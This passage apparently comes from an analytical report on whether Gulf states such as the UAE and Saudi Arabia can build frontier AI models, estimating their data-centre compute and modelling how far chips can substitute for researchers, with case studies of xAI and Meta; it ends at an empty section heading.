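Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

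Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Emirati officials are redesigning the campus. The first phase will go ahead with added protection against air attack. Officials will probably spread the rest over several sites in the country, and they are considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The redesign also includes missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule, but they are more likely to increase the cost and lengthen the schedule than to reduce either.

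Dispersal would also make very large training runs harder. Separate sites are fine for serving users or running hundreds of small experiments, but the chips in a single very large run exchange data constantly, which is much easier when they are all in one place. If later phases consist of many sites of 100 or 200 MW, the UAE could have several gigawatts in total but be able to run a gigawatt-scale training job only over slow links between cities.

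### Saudi Arabia's build-out

Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centres of all kinds in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. Humain plans 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, and says the war has not delayed its plans. At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, the 2030 target would cost about $57 billion. The Public Investment Fund has $900 billion in assets but has told its companies to draw less on the state. Humain is therefore preparing to list its shares by 2029 and is looking for investors in a $2.5 billion data-centre fund. Without borrowing, the data-centre fund would pay for a little over 80 MW at the same price.

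Outside investors will want paying customers, which affects who uses the chips. In October 2026 Humain announced an 84 MW plan with Nvidia. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that 50 MW of it is for an unnamed US customer. That leaves 34 MW, or 40 per cent. Humain may sell some of this too, and its own chat application also needs chips. The company could use only the remainder for training.

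The kingdom also lacks the UAE's favoured status in the American export rules. Soliman, whom Hancock interviewed, thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. If Washington asked Saudi Arabia to cut its AI ties with China in return, as it asked the UAE, the kingdom might have to give up its new Arabic project with MiniMax.

### From megawatts to FLOP

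*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Like the H800, it peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At the same ratio, 200 MW would run about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. With a utilisation of 25 per cent, the first two buildings of the campus could perform in that time:

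180,000 × 10^15 × 0.25 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP

Denain and Wu's utilisation range of 15 to 35 per cent gives a total of 2.3 to 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's fleet included older chips, so a new site should get more computation from the same electricity. If the 200 MW powered 100,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the total would be 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 25 per cent utilisation and about 7.6 × 10^26 at 35 per cent.

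K2 Horizon needed very little by comparison. For each token, a model does about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The total for pre-training is therefore 6 × active parameters × tokens. *K2-Horizon* gives 23.59 billion active parameters and 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest model:

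6 × 23.59 × 10^9 × 15.1 × 10^12 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 1/180 of the 200 MW site's 100-day total, so the site has enough capacity to do the flagship's pre-training in about 13 hours. If the buildings hold Blackwell chips, the fraction is 1/250 to 1/350. At $2 per chip-hour, the pre-training computation would cost around $5 million.

The institute's largest run was the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, not the flagship. By the same formula, it took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as the flagship. Although it is smaller, it uses all of its parameters for each token and was trained on more text, 22 trillion tokens. Pre-training all six models took about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the 200 MW could do in a little over two days.

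Experiments, synthetic data and post-training used compute in addition to the final training run. Final runs made up between 10 and 23 per cent of R&D compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If the institute's share was similar, its whole programme used between 4 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10 to 23 days of the site's capacity. This assumption is rough, because the institute's heavy use of synthetic text may have taken more compute than usual. Even so, developing the best model any Gulf state has made took a small fraction of the compute that the first two buildings could supply in a year.

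Timing is part of the explanation. The institute released K2 Horizon three months before Khazna finished the buildings, so it must have trained the model elsewhere. But opening the site will not by itself give the institute more chips. A country hosting a data centre receives rent, jobs and perhaps some preferential access for local customers, while the tenants decide how to use the machines. When OpenAI uses its part of Stargate UAE to answer questions from users in India, that computing contributes nothing to an Emirati model.

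### How this compares with the leading companies

Even if an Emirati lab had the 200 MW to itself, it would have a small fraction of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI considers its company estimates tentative, but the gaps are too large for the uncertainty to matter much.

| Company or site | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | about 1.4 GW | probably over 1 million |
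| xAI, end of 2025 | no estimate | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| UAE–US AI Campus, first two buildings | 0.2 GW | about 180,000 |
| Humain's 84 MW plan, without the US customer | 0.034 GW | about 30,000 |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute. Together with Anthropic and xAI, it used 20 to 30 per cent. The AI labs inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15 per cent, so the five labs used a little less than half. The 200 MW site would have been 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world total then. The total has probably at least doubled in 2026, so the site's share will be well under 1 per cent when it opens.

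The leading labs are also adding computing power faster than anyone in the Gulf. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast is more than 10 GW in 2027. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW by 2030, which is what OpenAI had in 2025. But OpenAI had only 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, some months after it released GPT-4. A lab with 200 MW to itself would have more compute than OpenAI had then, and it could use three more years of published methods. That might be enough to follow the leaders at a distance, but it is about a tenth of what OpenAI needed to stay among them in 2025.

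Regional forecasts are higher. Soliman estimates that the six Gulf states could account for 5 to 10 per cent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so that share would have been 0.7 to 1.3 million. Soliman published the estimate in December 2025, before the war, and assumed that American chips would keep arriving. The estimate also covers all chips in the region, most of which would serve foreign tenants or ordinary business customers.

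### The share left for a state-backed lab

A forecaster who guesses at each share can use the formula at the start of the section to estimate a range of usable computing power for the end of 2030. The inputs below are assumptions chosen to cover the plausible cases for the Abu Dhabi campus, including any parts that officials move elsewhere in the country.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
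| Capacity built and filled with chips | 1 GW | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Share for Emirati users | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of that for the lab's research and training | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Left for the lab | 25 MW | 200 MW | 1.5 GW |

The high case is 60 times the low one. Construction accounts for a factor of four, and the two shares for a factor of 15. News about how the UAE allocates its chips should therefore change a forecast more than news about another gigawatt. In the middle case the lab gets the equivalent of today's first two buildings, which is less than 2 per cent of the power OpenAI expects to have in 2027. In the high case it would get about as much power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

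The Emirati government could legally pursue the high case. Its agencies can import chips without a licence and are not required to find American tenants, so a ministry could build a cluster for a national lab outside the campus. But the bureau could withdraw the exemption if it disliked the result, and controls on end uses such as weapons would still apply. The government would also give up the rent it could earn from tenants. Without a contract or a budget for such a cluster, a forecaster should stay near the middle case or below it.

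Whether any of these amounts would make up for a shortage of researchers is a separate matter.

### Buying a stake instead

A government can also invest the money in a company that already has a frontier model. Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and Humain in xAI, and MGX looks for opportunities across the industry. US policy has made some of these deals easier. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks, and Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that under the July export rule the parties must notify it in fewer cases.

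A minority stake brings a share of the profits and a vote. A large investor may also negotiate a board seat or regular information about the business, though CFIUS looks closely at foreign investors who would get access to sensitive technology. Investors can also attach commercial conditions. Hancock reports Humain's chief executive as saying that the company will invest only in businesses that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Such conditions bring jobs and tenants for the data centres, and the staff who come may pass on some of what they know.

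A stake does not let the investor see the model's weights, choose what the company trains or keep the service running in a dispute. Qatar's stake in Anthropic did not prevent the shutdown of the company's best models in June 2026, and Humain's shares are now in SpaceX, where AI is only one part of the business. xAI has since agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor. The deal may well be good for shareholders, but it does not help Saudi Arabia get a model of its own.

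At $2 per chip-hour, the $3 billion that Humain paid for its xAI stake would have rented about 170,000 H100-equivalents for a year. That is nearly as many as the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi can run, and a Saudi lab could have used all of them. Renting in the United States would also have avoided the export licence and the risk of missile attack. Renting has since become harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying up spare capacity and Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour has risen by about 30 per cent in 2026. A government that rents machines in another country also risks being cut off from abroad, which it wanted a national model to prevent.

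## Estimate how far computing power can replace researchers

A state that fills a data centre with chips for its own lab will still have far fewer experienced researchers than OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether the chips can make up for the shortage depends on how AI research combines compute and researchers. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. Much of the disagreement over whether compute or talent will decide the outcome is about one number in that formula, the elasticity of substitution.

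### A formula for research effort

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, to AI laboratories:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, the amount of useful research a lab does. K is its research compute and L is its research labour, which for now means the number of researchers. Each is a multiple of the leading lab's value, so the leader has F = K = L = 1. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the leader's mix of the two.

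σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. At exactly σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and economists use its limit instead, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

When σ is close to 0, compute and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. A firm with a hundred lorries and ten drivers can send out only ten loads at a time, and a state with a tenth of the leader's researchers would do about a tenth of the leader's research however many chips it bought. At σ = 1, extra chips can always make up for a shortage of people, but if the two are weighted equally, a lab with a tenth of the leader's researchers needs ten times the leader's compute to match it. Above 1, compute can do most of the research by itself,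 so a shortage of researchers matters little.

### Three times the compute and a tenth of the people

Suppose a state's lab has three times the leader's research compute, a tenth of its researchers, and equal weights (γ = 0.5). At σ = 0.3 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −2.33, and the formula gives:

F = [0.5 × 3^(−2.33) + 0.5 × 0.1^(−2.33)]^(−0.43) ≈ 0.13

The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ and smaller amounts of compute.

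| Research compute (leader = 1) | Researchers (leader = 1) | Effort at σ = 0.3 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The same lab is 17 per cent ahead of the leader or 87 per cent behind it, depending on σ. At σ = 0.3 the extra chips are almost worthless, and even an unlimited supply would leave the lab's research effort below 0.14 of the leader's. Compute helps much more if σ is only a little below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited researchers with today's compute would speed up progress about thirtyfold. Unlimited compute with today's researchers would give the same speed-up, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's staff could do about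 three times the leader's research. However, it would need some 80 times the leader's compute to draw level.

In the bottom row σ makes no difference. Effort always lies between K and L, so a lab with a tenth of both inputs does a tenth of the research under every theory. How well compute substitutes for researchers therefore matters only for a state that already has a compute advantage, and neither Gulf state is close to one. In the middle case for 2030, a national lab in Abu Dhabi would have 200 MW, while OpenAI expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027. If OpenAI used half of that for research and training, the Emirati lab would have 4 per cent as much, and with a tenth of the researchers its effort would be between 0.04 and 0.1 whatever σ is. The high case of 1.5 GW corresponds to the third row. Three times OpenAI's research compute would take about 15 GW, which is three times the entire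 planned campus.

Equal weights are a convenient assumption, but γ, the weight on compute, can be estimated from a lab's spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that a lab minimising its costs spends on compute and staff until the last dollar buys the same amount of research from either, so compute's share of the budget equals γ. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that share at 0.59 to 0.75. With γ = 2/3, the lab with three times the compute and a tenth of the staff reaches 0.97 at σ = 1, instead of 0.55 with equal weights. At σ = 0.3 it still reaches only 0.16. The weight therefore matters a great deal if σ is around 1 but hardly at all if σ is low.

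### Turning effort into months

Research effort still has to become better algorithms. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab improves its algorithms at the rate

θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms it already has and θ is a constant for productivity. The exponent φ captures whether further improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many people work in parallel. What matters over the long run is the ratio λ/(1−φ), the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 1, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen to a third each year while the inputs to research have also roughly tripled.

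If the return is 1, a lab that keeps its effort at a fixed fraction of the leader's ends up with the same fraction of the leader's algorithmic efficiency. Since efficiency triples each year, the lag is:

lag in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ F) ÷ ln 3

An effort of 0.55 gives a lag of six or seven months, and 0.13 gives a lag of about 22 months. With an effort of 1.17, the state would lead by less than two months. These figures don't account for copying, and a new lab would take years to settle at them.

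They also leave out the final training run, where a compute-rich state could recover some ground. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. If so, three times the leader's training compute would more than make up for having 0.55 of its efficiency, but a lab with 0.13 of its efficiency would reach only 0.4 of the leader's total. The extra compute helps only if the lab knows how to use a larger run, and even OpenAI did not know how to with GPT-5.

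### An estimate from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to measure σ for AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that replace researchers would soon run short of compute. The Gulf has the reverse problem, but the same σ applies to both because the formula treats the two inputs symmetrically.

Their method relies on prices. Between 2014 and 2024 a unit of computation became far cheaper while researchers' pay went up. If labs responded by buying a great deal more compute per employee, the two inputs must be easy to exchange. If the mix hardly moved, they must be hard to exchange. For a lab that minimises costs, the formula for F leads to:

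ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + σ × ln(γ ÷ (1 − γ))

H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The last term is constant, so σ is the slope of the line relating the log of compute per employee to the log of w/r. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, labs would double their compute per employee if σ were 0.3, increase it tenfold if σ were 1, and increase it about 380-fold if σ were 2.58.

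The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 firm-year observations, although the periods they list add up to 25. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, and training compute comes from Epoch AI's list of notable models. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each lab was probably using that year. Whitfill and Wu give each firm its own baseline, so the estimate depends on how each firm changed over time, not on differences between firms.

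The estimate is σ = 2.58, which is very favorable for a state that wants to replace researchers with computing power. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when errors in the data are simulated.

They then tried a different measure of compute. As models grow, the experiments that test ideas for them must grow too, so a fixed amount of compute pays for fewer useful experiments each year. The alternative model replaces K with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of its largest models:

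E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x, which is at least 1, allows for experiments that are smaller than full scale but still informative. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is a reliable guide, x is 1,000. This change adds the size of the training run to the regression as an explanatory variable, and σ drops to −0.10. The standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 with simulated data errors. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, so the sensible reading is that σ is about 0. A state with a tenth of the researchers would then do a tenth of the research.

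### Why the two models disagree

Both models use the same companies and years, but they price compute differently. The raw-compute model uses the price of one arithmetic operation, which fell steeply. The experiments model uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, and it rose faster than wages. Labs shifted their budgets towards compute over this period. In the raw-compute model, they were shifting towards the input that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if compute and researchers were interchangeable. In the experiments model, they were shifting towards the input that was getting more expensive, which makes sense only if they couldn't do without it.

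A state that is short of staff needs to know how much more one researcher can learn with ten times the usual compute. The researcher might learn nearly ten times as much by running a much larger experiment or having software try hundreds of settings automatically. But the gain could be small if thinking of the next test and interpreting the last one already take up the whole day.

Whitfill and Wu see merit in each model. The data for raw compute are better, but if the raw-compute model were correct, adding the size of the training run should not have changed its estimate, and the estimate changed drastically. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 2.58. Another is that, with equal weights, it implies that a lab with three times the leader's compute and no researchers would do 97 per cent of the leader's research. The formula may describe small changes in the mix of compute and researchers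 well enough but still fail for a lab with a tenth of the usual staff, and none of the four companies had so few.

### Problems with the data

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. No lab published it, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Later figures from Denain and Wu, who also co-wrote the first study, put the cost of experiments and other development work at 3.4 to 9.4 times that of the final training runs. For OpenAI in 2024, this makes the assumed figure too low by a factor of about 28. The error is somewhat smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

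A constant error would not bias the raw-compute estimate, because the constant term would absorb it, but an error that changed over the years would. If labs devoted a growing share of their compute to experiments as chips got cheaper, the true σ is above 2.58, and if the share shrank, it is lower. Denain and Wu have figures for only one year per company, so we can't tell which happened.

This is a bigger problem for the experiments model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then every lab ran the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. The model is supposed to measure how labs trade experiments against staff, but only staff vary in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model accounts for 98 per cent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong".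 So the σ of about 0 is not strong evidence that a state's extra chips would be useless.

Their checks on smaller samples and different inputs add to the doubt. The last column of the table gives the compute that a lab with a tenth of the leader's staff would need to match the leader, assuming equal weights and the σ for raw compute.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments | Compute needed to match the leader |
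|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 | 2.5 times |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 | 3.7 times |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 | 2.5 times |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 | 2.6 times |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 | 24 times |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 | 2.4 times |

Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar. But the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, while the others are above it, and using it raises the compute a state would need about tenfold. The estimate for 2020 onwards covers the period most like the present, but its standard error is 0.67, so it can't be distinguished from 1.

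The headcounts include sales and operations staff, which is harmless only if researchers' share of employees stayed constant. They also don't account for differences in researchers' quality. Accounting for quality would add a term, (1 − σ) × ln(quality), to the equation. If labs raised pay partly to attract better people, leaving this term out pulls both estimates towards 1, so the true values for the two models could be even further apart than 2.58 and 0.

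A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. Theorists meanwhile assume an elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the elasticity of substitution between the tasks that make up AI research is between 0 and 1, and leaves a full account of the roles of compute to later work.

### What insiders' guesses imply

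Without good data, guesses by people who work on these models have some value. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought that ten times more compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. With a two-thirds weight on compute, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.6 at σ = 0.3, 4.6 at σ = 1 and 6.2 at σ = 2.58. The researcher's guess fits a σ of about 1 and is very hard to reconcile with a low σ. However, it comes from a programme with plenty of researchers, where compute is the scarcer input.

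Cunningham and colleagues suggest collecting such guesses systematically. Their ideal experiment would randomise how much staff and compute teams inside a lab receive, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI systems as the staff. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Asking about doubling would not be enough to estimate σ, though. With equal weights, doubling compute alone speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 at σ = 0.3, 1.41 at σ = 1 and 1.47 at σ = 2.58, and few managers could tell the last two apart. A tenfold increase would give factors of 1.3, 3.2 and 4.6, which are easier to distinguish.

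Ho and Whitfill also call for randomised compute budgets and for tests of whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They acknowledge that only a lab able to afford a frontier run can test at that scale. A compute-rich state could do so, and it has strong reason to want the results.

### A lab with good chips and weaker people

These formulas use the number of researchers, but people who expect talent to decide the outcome are mostly talking about skill. They can point to a thought experiment in which a lab has all of OpenAI's compute, but its staff think more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's average one. If that lab would fall far behind, compute is a poor replacement for skilled people.

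In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare two hypothetical AI companies. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier company. SlowCorp has the same total compute but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the time, and no researcher above NormalCorp's median. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its time to match everything SlowCorp achieved, which would make SlowCorp at least ten times less productive. They use the comparison to argue that a large, fast workforce of automated researchers would speed up progress by a similar factor, but it applies equally well to a state that has the chips and lacks the researchers.

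The formula can also convert this guess into a σ. SlowCorp has 250 times less labour than NormalCorp, before any allowance for skill. With equal weights, that makes it about 16 times less productive at σ = 1 but only 2.9 times less productive at σ = 2.58. Even with no labour, it would be only 3.1 times less productive at σ = 2.58. Greenblatt's intuition is therefore inconsistent with the raw-compute estimate of 2.58, just as the Gemini researcher's is inconsistent with a σ of 0.3. Both intuitions are compatible with a σ of around 1, which is the best working value for a forecaster, though anything from 0.5 to 1.5 would not be surprising.

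One objection to the thought experiment is that people lose time starting projects and switching between them, so a week of work is worth less than a fiftieth of a year, and some of SlowCorp's trouble comes from haste. Greenblatt and Lifland accept this. A more important objection is that today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips. A lab that suddenly lost most of its staff would struggle, but one that had always had few people and many chips would already have automated much of its testing and tuning. A new state-backed lab could be built that way from the start, but it would need experienced researchers to invent some of its working methods.

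Another reply is that any balanced operation suffers when one input collapses. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, while one with a hundred times as much gains almost nothing, so a slowdown at SlowCorp need not imply a speed-up elsewhere. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is so narrowly balanced, since the compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet, the image-recognition model of 2012, and neither compute nor researchers have become useless. Whitfill and Wu's model weakens that point by measuring compute in near-frontier experiments, whose supply has grown much less because each one now needs more compute.

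### What very high pay implies

Differences in salary don't settle how much skill matters in AI research. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (Epoch AI, 2026) roughly estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000 a year, while the most sought-after people at frontier labs earn more than $30 million, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues. One explanation is that the highest-paid researchers are many times more productive. They may be better at choosing which experiments to run, an ability called research taste, or they may be able to make many changes in a single large run where others would have to test each one separately.

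Epoch AI argues that the gap in pay would be large even if the gap in ability were small. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs only when one person's work reaches a very large market, as a singer's recordings do, and a larger number of lesser performers cannot replace the best one. AI research meets the first condition because a better training method improves a model that hundreds of millions of people use. It meets the second because labs can run only a limited number of experiments, so adding people does not help much.

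Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher does not help, because the pair would get the same two insights. That one extra insight makes the superstar worth a fortune to a company in a close race.

The illustration implies, though Epoch AI does not say so, that a compute-rich state could close the gap by adding compute but not by adding people. A lab that gets insights from two experiments in ten would match the superstar by running 15, and with 30 it would have twice as many insights. This is the best argument that chips can replace taste. But a sensible lab tries its most promising ideas first, so the later experiments will succeed less often, and someone still has to design and interpret them. If a state had less compute than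 the leader and could run only three experiments instead of ten, even a lab full of superstars would get only about one insight.

High pay has other explanations too. Leading researchers know the results of expensive experiments that their competitors have not run, and many of them manage large teams. A government that pays $30 million for one of them buys some of that knowledge, which loses value as the field moves on. Labs may also misjudge how much these people are worth. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality, because the available tests use small, isolated tasks rather than projects with millions of lines of code and many contributors.

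Greenblatt and Lifland add that the best researchers matter more than the typical one, so a lab gains a lot from having a few of them and less from adding more. If so, a state does not have to match OpenAI's headcount. If its lab had three times the leader's compute and a tenth as many researchers, each worth three of the leader's average researchers, L would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. With equal weights, effort would then rise from 0.13 to 0.40 at σ = 0.3, from 0.55 to 0.95 at σ = 1, and from 1.17 to 1.38 at σ = 2.58. This calculation assumes that one researcher three times as good can do the work of three, but Ho and Whitfill point out that there is very little data on whether quality can replace numbers in this way.

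## Compare companies that had one input and lacked the other

Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had plenty of chips before they had strong research teams, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had strong teams but far fewer chips. These cases are imperfect experiments because a company that notices a shortage fixes it. But they show how long that takes and how much it costs, which a compute-rich state needs to know.

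Headcounts are the least reliable figures in this comparison. Companies rarely disclose how many people work on their frontier models, so the numbers below are founding team sizes or press estimates from a particular date.

### Companies that had the chips first

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 colleagues, most of whom came from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. xAI rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2, and in September 2024 it started the first 100,000 chips of Colossus, its own data centre in Memphis. By the end of that year it had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is slightly more than the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus can run. Anthropic had about as many, and OpenAI had nearly twice as many.

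xAI's Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index from its release in July 2025 until GPT-5 came out four weeks later. The test for leading requires a month at the top of two indices, so Grok 4 fell just short. Still, a two-year-old company with a hired team had the best model by one common measure.

The lead didn't last. SpaceX, Musk's space company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued the lab at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The lab, now called SpaceXAI, recovered on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Grok 4.3 scored 38, Grok 4.5 scored 56 in July 2026, and Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5.

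Grok 4.5 was also the first model that the lab trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes programming software, in 2026. The purchase brought in engineers and a large group of programmers who were paying customers. But the second Colossus site also gained about 110,000 chips between January and April, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 18-point jump came from people, customers or hardware.

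Grok 4.7 followed in September. In SpaceXAI's own comparison, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of seven tests and lost to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on four. Its widest loss was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks that take several hours, where it scored 38.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 57.9. Cursor, which is now part of SpaceXAI, runs one of the seven tests.

Colossus cost about $6 billion in 2024. SpaceX then spent $12.7 billion on AI facilities in 2025, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The total of about $26 billion bought roughly one gigawatt, close to the $30 billion price of Stargate UAE. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the social network X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025.

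SpaceX now rents much of this capacity to other developers. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026, and the start-up Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. A company that could use all its chips to build better models would have little reason to rent them to rivals. The deals don't prove that SpaceXAI was short of talent, because the rent also covers losses, but they suggest that its chips were worth more when other companies' researchers used them.

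The contrast is sharper with Anthropic, which had almost the same compute as xAI at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a year later Anthropic had about twice as much as xAI. Anthropic's customers paid for much of the difference. A good team makes a model that people pay for, and the revenue buys more chips, so the compute gap at the end of 2025 was partly a result of the talent gap a year earlier.

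Meta offers the best before-and-after comparison. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. In April 2025 it released the first Llama 4 models, which disappointed outside testers. It never released the largest model, Behemoth, which it had trained on 32,000 H100s. Meta then spent $15 billion on a deal to hire the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, recruited researchers from its rivals and reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher".

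The new lab released its first model about ten months later, on 8 April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. The fourth in the series, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), followed in September. Its strongest version, at first available only to Meta's partners, scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only two Claude models ranked higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), so Meta had gone from an embarrassment to third place in about 15 months.

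Meta's compute does not explain the change. Its supply rose from about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about a million a year later, but OpenAI's grew even faster. Meta's compute fell from 64 per cent of OpenAI's before the hiring drive to 57 per cent after it. The estimates for Meta are rough, and the percentage could actually have risen, but the new staff and the reorganisation are the more likely cause. This is encouraging for a state, but Meta already had thousands of engineers, working data centres and years of experience with large models, so the hires didn't have to build a company as well.

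Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the lab's most capable model yet in October. The model scored 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), on a newer and harder version of the index than the one that produced the 62. Also in October, Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, which its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as the best open-weight model from an American company. By December, according to Raschka, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it.

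Even so, a model six months behind the best closed ones is a modest result for a company with Amazon's resources. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic may have been using about 58 per cent of them at the end of 2025. Epoch AI does not know how many chips Amazon's own model builders have, so the case is weak evidence of what they could do with more. It does show that a company that owns chips may earn more by serving a stronger laboratory than by supplying its own. G42 faces the same choice in Abu Dhabi.

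### Companies that had the researchers first

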